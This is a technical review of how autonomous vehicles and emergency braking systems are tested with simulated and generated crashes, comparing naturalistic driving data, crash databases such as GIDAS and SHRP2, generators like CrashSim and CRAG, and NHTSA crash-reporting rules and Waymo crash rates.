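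By design, the simulated drivers in the 2021 and 2023 studies never brake harder than 4 m/s², about half of what a driver can reach in an emergency, so the worst "lead vehicle decelerating" crashes in NHTSA's typology can't occur in the simulations. The simulated drivers also choose each action from the current positions and speeds alone, so failing to react in one second doesn't make them more likely to fail in the next. If a driver has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to react in any one second, three independent failures in a row have a one in a million chance. But a real driver who misses the first second because of a phone will probably miss the next two as well, so the true chance could be thousands of times higher. Such a driver may well be at the wheel in the most common AV crash in Wiacek's data, in which a following car hits a stopped AV.

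Feng and colleagues compared speeds and gaps in 20,000 simulated kilometres of ordinary traffic with the recordings and found a close match. This is good evidence that the simulation reproduces normal driving, but very little evidence that it reproduces crashes. A stricter check would compare the mix of crash types in the unaltered simulation with weighted CRSS records for the same kind of road, light and weather.

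The Michigan researchers acknowledge much of this. They expect cheaper sensors on cars and roads to supply far more data, and say their method can include weather and other road users once the data exist. The 2023 study covers only two of the six layers of a scenario, the road's shape and the moving objects. Liu and Feng propose three broader remedies: making better use of rare events, building AI that can reason through situations it has seldom seen, and preventing dangerous situations, for example with roadside sensors that detect hazards around corners. Dense reinforcement learning, their main example of the first remedy, greatly reduces the number of tests. But the critical moments it learns from come from the same simulated traffic, so it adds no information about what people do in an emergency.

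Another option is to model why drivers make mistakes instead of waiting to record them. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) assumes that drivers choose sensibly but with limited judgement, and uses this to estimate the probability of rare events from ordinary recordings. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well that assumption describes real driver errors. Other work combines ordinary driving data with real crashes, as *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does using surveillance video, and a later section covers this approach. The next section describes research on how much a safety estimate for automated emergency braking changes when it is based on crash data instead of ordinary driving.

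## Emergency braking tested on crash data and on naturalistic data

Developers of automated emergency braking (AEB) want to estimate how many crashes a system will prevent before they put it on the road. They usually add the system to reconstructed crashes in simulation and count how many still happen. Many countries have no reconstructed crashes, but researchers can record ordinary traffic almost anywhere. *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* (Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe, 2022) tested whether such recordings could replace crash data. It simulated two AEB designs on real rear-end crashes and on crashes generated from recordings that contained none. Olleja and Bärgman worked at Chalmers University of Technology, and Lübbe at Autoliv, which makes car safety systems and helped fund the study.

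### Making crashes from safe drives

In the recordings, a car brakes and the driver behind responds in time. The researchers created crashes by removing that response. Once the lead car's deceleration reached 1 m/s², the following car kept a constant speed until it hit the lead car, as if its driver were asleep.

They used three sources:

- **highD**, the drone recordings of German highways. They selected pairs of cars in which the lead car braked at 2 m/s² or more and the other followed within five seconds. In 361 of these events, the cars left the drone's view before the simulated collision. The other 378 became crashes.
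- **SHRP2**, the recordings from American volunteers' cars. Of 211 near-crashes, 21 lacked complete motion data, 17 did not end in a collision even with a sleeping driver, and in 42 the lead car braked more than once. This left 131 crashes.
- **GIDAS**, the German accident study, for comparison. It had 134 rear-end crashes on highways with reconstructed motion.

The following driver braked in many of the 134 real crashes, so those crashes don't match the sleeping-driver assumption. GIDAS had 46 crashes that matched more closely, in which the lead car braked and the following driver didn't, but only 7 of them had motion data, too few for a useful AEB simulation. Olleja and colleagues therefore compared impact speeds with both sets and ran the AEB systems on the 134.

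Losing the 361 highD events probably makes that dataset look more dangerous than it is, because when a crash takes longer to develop, the cars are more likely to leave the 420-metre stretch before it happens.

### The two braking systems

The basic system brakes at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash. After a delay of 0.08 seconds, the deceleration builds up to 10 m/s² within 0.2 seconds. The researchers assumed this very hard braking for every car in all weather.

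The second system also considers whether the driver could steer around the lead car. When the basic system would brake, it simulates a swerve that clears the other car by a metre with at most 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which the researchers take as the limit of comfort. If the swerve works, the system waits one time step and checks again. This is meant to avoid annoying a driver who is about to overtake, but it also delays help for a driver who is asleep.

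The swerve depends on how far the two cars overlap sideways, which the SHRP2 data did not show. The researchers took overlaps from highD and simulated each SHRP2 crash with a range of them. They then weighted the results, so some of their SHRP2 counts are not whole numbers.

### Why the generated crashes were too mild

The impact speed, the difference between the two cars' speeds when they touch, was much higher in the real crashes than in either generated set. This is surprising because the generated sets assume a driver who never reacts, which is close to the worst case, while many of the real drivers did react. The 46 real crashes without braking had impact speeds similar to those of all 134 real crashes, especially between 10 and 20 m/s. The gap therefore comes mainly from how the cars were moving before anyone could react.

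If the following car holds its speed, then

impact speed = speed difference at the start + speed the lead car has since lost.

In ordinary car-following, the first term is close to zero. It was at most 10 km/h in 89% of the highD crashes and 75% of the SHRP2 crashes, but in only 13% of the GIDAS crashes. In 74 of the 134 GIDAS crashes (55%), the lead car braked at less than 1 m/s² or not at all. Many of these are catch-up crashes, in which a fast car hits a much slower or stationary one.

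If two cars are travelling 30 metres apart at 30 m/s (67 mph), and the lead car slows by 2 m/s² for three seconds and then continues at 24 m/s, a sleeping driver in the second car hits it 6.5 seconds after it began to brake. The impact speed is only 6 m/s, and the basic AEB system needs about 3 metres to prevent the collision. If the same driver instead reaches the end of a queue moving at 5 m/s, the impact speed is 25 m/s and the system needs about 36 metres. If a car moving at 5 m/s enters the driver's path only 20 metres ahead, the system can only cut the impact speed to about 18 m/s.

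The selection rule for highD required the lead car to brake, which excluded catch-up events. In *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, Olleja (2024) doubts that a different rule would have helped much. Nearly all cars in dense traffic travel at similar speeds, and a drone would have to hover over the end of a traffic jam at the right moment to film a fast car approaching it.

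The near-crashes came closer to real crashes in timing. Olleja and colleagues measured the time from the start of the lead car's braking to the collision, which shows how long a driver or system has to respond. This time was similar in the SHRP2 crashes and in the 60 GIDAS crashes where the lead car braked at 1 m/s² or more. The highD crashes took much longer to develop because their lead cars mostly braked gently.

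### How many crashes the systems avoided

The percentages below follow from the number of crashes that remained in each simulation.

| | GIDAS | SHRP2 near-crashes | highD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes simulated | 134 | 131 | 378 |
| Remaining with the basic system | 22 | 12 | 11 |
| Avoided by the basic system | 84% | 91% | 97% |
| Remaining with the steering check | 34 | 19.9 | 41 |
| Avoided with the steering check | 75% | 85% | 89% |

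A developer who had only highD would expect the basic system to miss 3 crashes in 100, but it missed 16 in 100 of the real crashes. The remaining crashes were also milder in the generated sets, which would further inflate an estimate of injuries prevented.

The evidence on SHRP2 is less clear. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the share of avoided crashes was similar to that in GIDAS, but Olleja emphasizes in a 2024 thesis that the systems avoided a larger share of the generated crashes than of the real ones. Because the samples are small, the 7-point difference for the basic system has a 95% range of roughly −1 to 15 points, so the data fit either description.

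Fewer crashes remained with the basic system than with the steering check on all three datasets, which supports the researchers' suggestion that near-crashes may be useful for comparing two systems. The size of the difference is less reliable. With the steering check, about 1.5 times as many crashes remained in GIDAS and 1.7 times as many in SHRP2, but 3.7 times as many in highD. A company deciding whether fewer false alarms are worth the extra crashes would judge the steering check much more harshly if it used highD.

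### False activations

Unlike a crash database, where every case is a crash, naturalistic recordings can show how often a system brakes unnecessarily. Olleja and colleagues ran both systems on the original highD and SHRP2 events, with the drivers' real braking restored.

| | Events | Basic system | With the steering check |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 378 | 4 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| SHRP2, all speeds | 131 | 28 (21%) | 24.8 (19%) |
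| SHRP2, at least one car reaching 60 km/h | 42 | 7 (17%) | 5.9 (14%) |

All four highD activations happened below 3 m/s in traffic jams, where swerving helps little. The steering check removed about three of the 28 SHRP2 activations, fewer than the researchers had expected.

The label "false" is also doubtful for SHRP2. The researchers counted every activation as false, but these were near-crashes in which the driver only just avoided a collision, and some drivers would presumably have welcomed the help. The highD figure is easier to interpret. Four activations in about 28,000 vehicle miles would be at least one per 7,000 miles, which is uncomfortably frequent, though four events give only a very rough rate.

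### How far the results apply

The comparison between highD and GIDAS is the cleanest, since both cover German highways. However, highD is a small dataset filmed on straight stretches of road, so the poor result may not apply to much larger samples of everyday driving. Capturing many crashes through sample size alone would take an enormous amount of driving. SHRP2 collected more than 3,900 years of participants' everyday driving, by the researchers' count, and captured 125 rear-end crashes.

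The SHRP2 events are American near-crashes from all kinds of roads, while the GIDAS events are German crashes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. Only 42 of the 131 SHRP2 events involved a car that reached 60 km/h, and lower speeds alone would make the crashes milder. The study therefore can't show how well near-crashes on American highways would represent American highway crashes. Olleja and colleagues lacked suitable American crash data with motion, and they recommend repeating the comparison with better-matched events.

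GIDAS has its own bias, because it includes only crashes in which investigators suspect an injury. Some of the generated crashes may therefore resemble real minor collisions that GIDAS leaves out. Olleja and colleagues reply that injuries matter most in a safety assessment. Focusing on injuries is reasonable for a system meant to save lives, but it means that 84% is not an estimate for all rear-end crashes.

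The sleeping-driver assumption strengthens the main finding. Most real drivers would brake at some point, so a more realistic driver model would have made the generated crashes even milder and moved them further from the real ones, as Olleja points out.

The percentages do not apply to a complete AV. AEB acts in the last second or two, so the five seconds before impact in the GIDAS reconstructions are enough to test it. An AV would probably start slowing sooner, so its simulation has to begin earlier, as Scanlon and colleagues' did. The test also puts the system in the following car, which is rarely the AV's position in real rear-end crashes.

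The choice of data also seems to matter for complete driving systems. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* tested five planners, the software that chooses a car's path, in recorded nuScenes traffic and in nuCrash, a set of generated scenes based on real crashes. The planners differed much more on nuCrash. This shows that dangerous scenes separate good planners from bad ones, but the generated scenes can't be used to determine how often each planner would crash on the road.

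### Replacing the sleeping driver

Bärgman and other researchers at Chalmers later built a more realistic model of how rear-end crashes happen. It gives the following driver four possible failings:

- looking away from the road;
- following too closely;
- braking less hard than possible;
- not responding at all, as when drowsy.

The team took 103 GIDAS rear-end crashes and removed the following driver's evasive action. They replayed each crash many times with different glance lengths from SHRP2 and different levels of braking, and added a 10% share of drivers who never respond. Some crashes produced many more collisions than others, so the team weighted the results to give each original crash roughly equal influence.

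The comparison with real crashes used delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. When two cars of equal weight collide, delta-v is about half the impact speed. The average was 17.8 km/h in the real crashes and 13.6 km/h in the generated ones. The two averages should differ even if the model is perfect, because the model generates collisions of every severity and GIDAS contains only those with injuries. The lower average is therefore not enough to show that the model again produces crashes that are too mild.

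The team therefore estimated how GIDAS selects crashes. They assumed that 70% of all rear-end crashes cause only property damage, and used Swedish insurance data to estimate how severe those are. The result was a curve for the relative chance that a crash enters GIDAS:

p(Δv) = 1 / (1 + e^(4.15 − 0.388Δv)), with Δv in km/h.

A crash with a delta-v of 5 km/h has about a 10% chance of passing the filter, and one of 20 km/h about 97%. With the filter, the average delta-v of the generated crashes rose to 17.5 km/h, 0.3 km/h below that of the real ones. The expected share of people with at least moderate injuries also matched GIDAS almost exactly, whereas without the filter it was 21% too low. A builder who skipped the filter would have rejected a reasonable model. Worse, adjusting a model until its unfiltered crashes matched GIDAS would produce far too many severe crashes.

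The team ran the same check on a simpler model, in which the driver reacts to the lead car's brake lights after a delay. Its average was 22.6 km/h, and it more than doubled the expected share of serious injuries. It also could not simulate 35 of the 103 crashes, because the lead car was standing still or never braked. A model based on brake lights can't represent the catch-up crashes that were missing from the recordings.

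The close match is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, it depends on the 70% assumption. Varying the share between 55% and 85% moved the filtered average by about 2.6 km/h, several times the remaining error. Second, the team initially used glances from a Swedish study, none longer than 2.6 seconds. They switched to SHRP2 after realising how much the rare long glances mattered, and the fit improved. The reason for switching was sound, but it meant the test was no longer fully independent of the result.

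Third, too many real crashes fell towards the severe end of their own replays. If the model were right, a real crash would be as likely to fall among the mildest tenth of its replays as among the most severe tenth. The model can therefore misjudge individual situations even when the two sets of crashes have nearly the same average.

The model also doesn't overturn the 2022 result, because it starts from real crashes. The slow queue, the late cut-in and the approach speed came from GIDAS, and the model varied only the following driver's behavior. If it had started from recorded car-following, it would still have had no catch-up crashes to vary.

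Olleja has the same concern about traffic simulations such as those from Michigan, and found none whose crashes had been compared with real ones for delta-v or injury risk. The Michigan team checked impact speeds in 2023, but it compared one simulation with another built on the same recordings, so the check can't show whether the simulated crashes match real ones.

### What police reports could add

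Police records lack motion data, so they can't be used directly to compare how a braking system performs on crash data and on naturalistic data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) makes a different, more recent comparison, using CRSS records as a human baseline for reported AV crashes.

CRSS could instead correct the mix of crashes in a generated set. Olleja and colleagues suggest weighting each scenario type by its share in a more representative crash database. The NHTSA typology gives a rough idea of the effect. If about half of its "lead vehicle stopped" crashes involved a car that had been stopped for some time, the lead car was already stopped or moving slowly in roughly 43% of the crashes that NHTSA's three AEB test situations represent.

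Suppose an AEB system avoids 95% of crashes behind a braking car and 75% of catch-up crashes. In a generated set with only 10% catch-up crashes, it would avoid 93% of the total. If the set is reweighted so that catch-up crashes make up 43%, their national share, the estimate falls to 86%, and about twice as many crashes remain. Reweighting works only if the set contains some catch-up crashes, because a count of zero stays zero under any weight. It also assumes that the speeds within each crash type are realistic, which can't be checked from the police codes.

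Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, describes two opposite biases that remain in generated crashes. Crashes generated from non-crash recordings tend to be too mild, while those generated from in-depth crash databases tend to be too severe because the databases favour crashes with injuries. One way to address both biases is to combine the two kinds of data, as Wu, Flannagan and colleagues did for rear-end crashes in *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*. They offer the resulting dataset as a benchmark for other generators.

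## Generators that combine crash data with recorded driving

Simulating a rear-end crash requires data on how both cars moved in the seconds before impact, and a fair assessment needs this for minor crashes as well as severe ones. No single database supplies all of it. For example, *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios* (Wu, 2026) reports 1,125 rear-end crashes in CISS, only 113 of which had recorder data from both cars. The generator that Wu and colleagues built at Chalmers in 2024 therefore takes different parts of the crash from different sources and weights them to fit together.

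### Three incomplete sources

| Source | Crashes used | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP2 | 116, of which 37 show both cars | Recorded speed of the striking car, from the lightest contact upwards | Severe crashes (the highest delta-v is 7.4 m/s) |
| CISS | 408 | Recorder speed of the striking car | Crashes in which no car needed towing |
| GIDAS | 861 | Reconstructed speeds of both cars and the gap between them | Crashes without injury |

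The generator also uses 132 recorded speed profiles of lead cars, 83 from SHRP2 and 49 from CISS.

Only SHRP2 includes crashes with neither an injury nor a tow, so Wu used its distribution of delta-v as the reference for severity and added CISS and GIDAS data to better cover severe crashes. The generated set is meant to represent American rear-end crashes of every severity, but its representativeness depends heavily on a few dozen crashes that SHRP2 happened to record at six sites.

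The usual way to correct a biased sample is to sort the crashes into bins and weight each bin to match the reference, but this fails when a bin is empty. Wu and colleagues instead draw a point from the reference distribution, find the real crashes nearest to it, and divide one unit of weight among them, giving more to the closer ones. After many draws, each crash's total is its weight. Of the 524 striking-car records from SHRP2 and CISS, 324 received a weight above zero. Because the method always finds a neighbour, it uses crashes at the edge of a gap in place of the missing ones. That is reasonable for a narrow gap, but it adds no information about what happens inside a wide one.

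A second problem was that in 15% of the cases with data on both cars, most of them from GIDAS, the striking car was listed at exactly 50 km/h five seconds before impact. The investigators had probably assumed the speed limit because they lacked better evidence. After Wu and colleagues reweighted the cases to match the recorded data, the correlation between the two cars' initial speeds rose from 0.53 to 0.78. Without the reweighting, the generator would have paired fast following cars with slow lead cars too often.

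### Modelling the two cars

The lead car mostly doesn't react to the car behind, so the generator gives it a fixed speed profile with up to three straight segments. The car might cruise, brake hard for a second and then roll at a steady 3 m/s until the impact. The final speed, two accelerations and three durations describe this profile. When there is little evidence, GIDAS reconstructions usually assume a single constant acceleration, which rules out such sequences.

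The following car needs a driver who responds. Its model has three parts. When the driver isn't braking, a standard car-following formula sets the acceleration:

a = a_max [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d*/d)²],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed limit, d the gap to the lead car and d* the gap the driver wants. A separate model decides when and how hard the driver brakes. It accumulates evidence from the growth of the lead car's image in the driver's eye, and allows for a glance away from the road that continues after the cars are five seconds from colliding. The third part covers an odd pattern in the GIDAS data. Both cars are standing still, and the one behind pulls away and drives into the other as if it weren't there. This accounts for 9.2% of the weighted crashes.

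Together with the starting speed and gap, the two models describe a crash with twelve numbers. No source has all twelve, so Wu and colleagues sampled the lead car's profile and the two cars' starting states separately and paired those that agreed on the lead car's initial speed and hardest braking. They simulated each pair and kept it only if the cars collided within 0.2 seconds of the five-second mark, because the crash data cover the last five seconds before impact. This produced 5,000 crashes, which they reweighted to correct the distortion from discarding the other simulations.

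### How well the output fits

In 54% of the weighted crashes that the generator had to reproduce, the following car was already closing on a slower or stationary car five seconds before impact. These include the catch-up crashes that were missing from the highD recordings. In another 16%, both cars were standing still at that point, as in a queue at a traffic light. Police records probably miss many crashes of this kind.

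Wu and colleagues ran 61 statistical comparisons between the generated crashes and their targets. Two showed a significant difference, and about three would be expected by chance. But chance is a poor explanation for one of them, in which the distributions of the starting gap differed by up to 50 percentage points among crashes where both cars started from rest. At v = 0, the desired gap d* in the car-following formula shrinks to a fixed standstill distance, so a driver who has stopped closer than that never starts moving and never crashes. The generator therefore produces too few crashes that begin with the cars almost touching. Wu and colleagues give the same general reason, that a model of everyday driving can't reproduce aggressive acceleration.

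The largest gap between the generated and reference delta-v distributions was 12 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With only 130 reference crashes, a gap of that size can easily fall short of significance. The generated crashes reach a delta-v of 13.8 m/s (31 mph), nearly twice the SHRP2 maximum.

### Similar enough for what?

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that two sets of crashes are alike, since a small sample can hide a large difference. In 2026 Wu, Sander and colleagues, in *Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios*, proposed testing instead whether the difference is too small to matter for a particular assessment. Their example is an AEB system, and the procedure has four steps:

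1. Choose the few metrics that matter for AEB. They used the lead driver's injury risk, each car's hardest braking, and the no-return time, which is the last moment at which braking at 9 m/s² would still prevent the crash.
2. For each metric, divide the reference crashes into five bins of 20% each, and find the share of synthetic crashes in each bin.
3. Simulate the AEB system on the reference crashes and weight each bin by the injury risk that remains. An average risk of 2% gives a weight of 1, and bins where the system does badly count for more.
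4. Compare the weighted differences with a tolerance set in advance.

If rᵢ and sᵢ are the reference and synthetic shares in bin i and ωᵢ is its weight, the two conditions are

max ωᵢ |sᵢ − rᵢ| / rᵢ ≤ 0.10 and Σ ωᵢ |sᵢ − rᵢ| ≤ 0.05.

In the paper's example, the synthetic shares are 22%, 18%, 16%, 18% and 26%, and the weights are 2.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The third bin is off by 20%, but its weight is low because AEB performs well there, so it contributes only 0.04 to the first condition. The last bin is off by 30% and contributes 0.24, so the set fails that condition. It also fails the second condition, with a total of 0.11. To allow for small samples, the method requires the whole 95% range of each figure to lie within the tolerance.

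Wu and colleagues tried this on three datasets: the original GIDAS rear-end crashes, the same crashes reweighted to match the reference on injury risk, and simulations that replayed the lead cars from the generator's 5,000 crashes 2,000 times each, with BMW's simulated driver in the car behind. The ranges below are for the first condition, which has a limit of 0.10.

| Metric | GIDAS, raw | GIDAS, reweighted | BMW's simulated driver |
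|---|---|---|---|
| Injury risk | 0.48–0.58, fails | 0.00–0.06, passes | 0.26–0.41, fails |
| No-return time | 0.30–0.39, fails | 0.00–0.05, passes | 0.04–0.20, fails |
| Lead car's hardest braking | 0.02–0.05, passes | 0.02–0.05, passes | 0.22–0.30, fails |
| Following car's hardest braking | 0.07–0.17, fails | 0.02–0.09, passes | 0.21–0.34, fails |

The raw GIDAS crashes are too severe, as expected from a database of injury crashes. The simulated driver's failure is harder to interpret. Only about 0.08% of the ten million runs ended in a crash, and 4,349 of the 5,000 starting situations produced none. More runs might have produced crashes in some of those situations, so Wu and colleagues don't draw a conclusion about the driver model from this result.

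The reweighted GIDAS set's passes are weaker evidence than they appear. The reweighting was designed to match injury risk, so only the other three metrics test the set. More importantly, Wu and colleagues drew the 200 reference crashes from the output of their own generator, not from real crashes. GIDAS supplied 861 of the roughly 900 real crashes used to train that generator on how the two cars move together, so an error in the German reconstructions could affect both sides of the comparison and go unnoticed.

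The test also compares one metric at a time, so two sets could match on all four and still combine them differently, for example by pairing the hardest braking with the wrong gaps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of 10% and 5% is a matter of judgement. Still, a builder's work is easier to check if they publish tolerances before running the test than if they show two similar curves.

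The generator covers only rear-end crashes, so it can't yet produce the left-turn crash from the earlier sections. According to Wu, the available data on sideways motion, lane changes and interactions among several vehicles are too unreliable to extend the generator.

### CrashSim

CrashSim, from October 2026, covers many more crash types and models each of them less closely. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* describes how it turns an ordinary nuScenes recording into a crash:

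1. GPT-4o, a model that can read images, receives an overhead picture of the scene, a text description and statistics on crash types. It picks the vehicle most likely to come into conflict with the ego vehicle, and what that vehicle might do.
2. The program searches a library of reconstructed SHRP2 events for the closest match, first by type of interaction, then by event, then by pattern of motion.
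3. It copies six seconds of the other vehicle's motion from that event, as half-second steps of distance and change of heading, and applies them from the chosen vehicle's position in the nuScenes scene.
4. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into vehicle paths in many small steps, generates the surrounding traffic. It learned from ordinary nuScenes driving, so without guidance it would produce few crashes. During the last steps, the program pulls the chosen vehicle towards the copied motion and the timing of the original driver's reactions, and penalises paths that leave the road.

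The copied motion makes CrashSim's crashes more like real ones. The emergency response took up 32% of the sequence before and during the collision in the real events, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and only 12% when CrashSim ran without the SHRP2 library. Two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, mostly had the other vehicle accelerating into the ego vehicle. CrashSim's drivers brake, though less than real drivers do. The SHRP2 library contains near-crashes as well as crashes, and few of the crashes are severe, so it is better evidence of how drivers behave in minor conflicts than in fatal ones.

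For crash types, CrashSim uses 16 categories from NHTSA's typology. Its developers measure the match by total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the real and generated shares of category i. This is the fraction of crashes that would have to change category for the two sets to agree. Over five broad groups, such as car-following and intersection conflicts, CrashSim scored 0.093, so about 9% of its crashes are in the wrong group. Strive and LD-scene were both further from the real shares, and so was CrashSim without its scene-reading model, at 0.281. A second measure over the 16 detailed categories put the generators in the same order.

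The comparison favours CrashSim because GPT-4o receives real crash-type statistics in its instructions, while the baselines had no such target. The match would also fail the Chalmers test. A TV of 0.093 means the absolute differences add up to 0.186, nearly four times the Chalmers limit for bins of weight 1. Part of the error comes from the nuScenes scenes, which contain many cars in adjacent lanes and so lead CrashSim to generate too many lane-change conflicts.

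The nuCrash dataset contains more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios built with CrashSim. Five planners were tested on it and on the original nuScenes recordings, each updating its path every half second as the scene developed. On a scale normalised across the planners, the gap between the best and the worst grew from 0.08 on nuScenes to 0.58 on nuCrash. Planners that had learned from recorded driving mostly had worse collisions, while the rule-based ones repeatedly swerved or braked abruptly, or failed to finish their routes.

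CrashSim built each scenario around the ego vehicle's original path, so if the other vehicles keep to their generated paths, a planner that drives more slowly may reach the conflict point after the danger has passed. Scanlon and colleagues timed the Waymo car's arrival to avoid this problem. CrashSim's developers list more reactive traffic among their next steps.

### Crashes made from traffic that never crashed

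*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* presents CRAG, a method that learns what risky situations look like and then steers simulated traffic towards them. The title suggests a similar combination of crash data and recorded driving, but CRAG's highway crashes are derived from highD, whose recordings contain no crashes.

*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* describes how researchers created collision states from recorded driving. They took a car that had just finished a lane change, found other vehicles that had been close to the same spot at any time in the recording, and shifted one in time so that both vehicles were in the same place at once. For example, if a car finishes its lane change at 30 m/s and a truck passed the same point 40 seconds earlier at 24 m/s, shifting the truck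 40 seconds later makes the car hit it at a relative speed of 6 m/s. The researchers collected 7,000 states this way for each of three collision types: frontal impacts, left sideswipes and right sideswipes.

The positions and speeds are real, but the two drivers never encountered each other. The car's driver changed lanes because the lane was free. With the truck there, that driver would probably have waited, and a driver who did pull out by mistake might have braked or swerved back. The shifted recording contains none of these reactions, so a model can learn from it where two vehicles are when they collide, but not how people get into crashes or try to escape them.

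In simulation, CRAG produced the intended sideswipe in 14.7% of runs for one side and 11.0% for the other, compared with about 1% for a simpler method. This saves time for testers looking for failures. But its realism check compares the generated collisions with the same shifted recordings it was trained on, so good agreement would show that CRAG had learned its training data, not that either set resembles real crashes.

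Stoler and colleagues extracted real crash motion from surveillance videos. They started with about 1,000 videos and dropped those with poor images, unavoidable collisions or too little footage before the event, which left 144 crash scenarios. Software then estimated the paths of the 385 road users involved. Among these road users, 142 braking manoeuvres made the situation safer, and 83 road users made it worse by not reacting at all. The shifted highD data lacks this kind of behaviour. When Stoler and colleagues trained driving software against traffic guided by these examples, the software's success rate rose by 9.2% on average. The scenarios can't serve as a sample of all crashes, because the videos were filtered to suit the training.

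All four systems draw on "crashes", but the word covers very different data:

| System | Motion before impact | Mix of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers generator | Recorded and reconstructed crashes, extended with driver models | Severity as in SHRP2, rear-end only |
| CrashSim | SHRP2 crashes and near-crashes, fitted into nuScenes traffic | NHTSA typology, altered by what the nuScenes scenes allow |
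| CRAG, highway | Ordinary highD driving, shifted in time | Equal numbers of three types |
| Stoler and colleagues | Crash videos, with estimated paths | The researchers' selection |

### Old proportions as a target

Of these systems, only CrashSim uses national statistics directly, as its crash-type shares. A tester can reweight a generated set to match those statistics, but reweighting can't correct the motion within a crash type. nuScenes covers only city streets, whereas the typology covers all kinds of American roads, including rural highways. CrashSim can therefore have the right share of car-following crashes even if all of them occur at city speeds.

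CRSS could provide a better target for city streets. It records the speed limit and whether the area is urban, so a builder could use recent years instead of 2004 to compute crash-type shares for the roads in an AV's operational design domain. The large categories would have enough records for this, but the rarest of the 16 might not.

Even current crash shares would suit some tests better than others. AEB assists a human driver, so it has to prevent the crashes human drivers have, and the proportions of those crashes are the right weights. An AV replaces the driver and has a different mix of crashes, as Wiacek's count showed. CrashSim's collisions mostly involve the front of the ego vehicle, which suits testing whether a planner causes crashes but gives little weight to crashes in which another car rear-ends the AV.

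The mix of scenarios can also determine which of two planners looks better. Suppose planner A fails 10% of car-following scenarios and 40% of intersection scenarios, and planner B fails 20% of both. In a set with 70% car-following and 30% intersection scenarios, A fails 19% overall and B fails 20%. With equal numbers of each, A fails 25% and B still fails 20%. A developer choosing between A and B would learn more from the separate failure rates, weighted by exposure, than from either total.

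## Scenarios from crashes of autonomous vehicles

A library built from human crashes tests a driving system on situations where people failed. An AV won't be drunk, drowsy or distracted by a phone, but it may misread a row of traffic cones or stop where no human driver would. If AVs fail in different situations from people, a car could pass every scenario in the library and still be dangerous. This is the most serious objection to using human crash data, and the invented example in the section on naturalistic driving showed how far human crash shares could mislead a tester. Data on AVs' own crashes can show whether they do fail differently.

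### What companies have to report

Since 2021 NHTSA has collected these crashes under its Standing General Order, which binds only the companies it names, 106 of them in May 2026. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, in force since June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The deadline is five days if:

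- someone died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing.

Companies must report other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they have to report only crashes in which the AV was the only vehicle involved or hit something.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential three fields that scenario builders need: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the written narrative of the crash. The narrative is the main source for the order of events, and without the version, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has since fixed the fault.

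The 2025 amendment introduced the damage threshold. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary AV. Such crashes were prominent in Wiacek's count, which ended just as the new rules began. The share of reports in which another car hits the AV from behind should therefore fall from mid-2025, even if the crashes themselves don't change.

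In May 2026, after receiving fourteen public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it is. It declined to collect data on mileage or near misses because it uses the reports to get early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a regulation.

The reports also vary in quality. Companies must file as soon as they hear of a crash, even if they have not verified it, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that one crash can appear more than once. Consumer Reports (2025) criticised the amendment for doing too little about companies that underreport.

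### How AV crashes differ

The best evidence on the objection comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers. To filter out the minor collisions in the federal reports, they read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the AV crashes met that standard, even counting doubtful cases.

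They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The last column below divides Waymo's relative rate for each crash type by its relative rate for all crashes. It shows how much larger or smaller the type's share of crashes is for Waymo than for human drivers.

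| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | Share of crashes compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 68% lower | – |
| Waymo hits another vehicle from behind | 91% lower | 0.3 times |
| Single vehicle | 85% lower | 0.5 times |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind | 40% lower | 1.9 times |

The Waymo car was struck from behind in about 87% of its rear-end crashes (0.60 / 0.69), while human drivers strike and are struck about equally often in such crashes.

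But so far, Waymo has had a lower crash rate than human drivers for every crash type in the table, though the size of the reduction varies widely. The data can't rule out a new kind of crash, because the categories also apply to human drivers.

The 40% figure adds to the evidence from Waymo's replays of fatal crashes, in which the software prevented no collision from behind. On real roads, Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers do, perhaps because they brake earlier or more gently. An AV evidently has some influence over whether another driver runs into it, so these crashes belong in a test library.

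According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo's advantage over human drivers ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and its crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, on a small sample. The results also depend on the coders' judgement of which crashes a person would report. But people don't report every crash they should, which makes the human rate too low and Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

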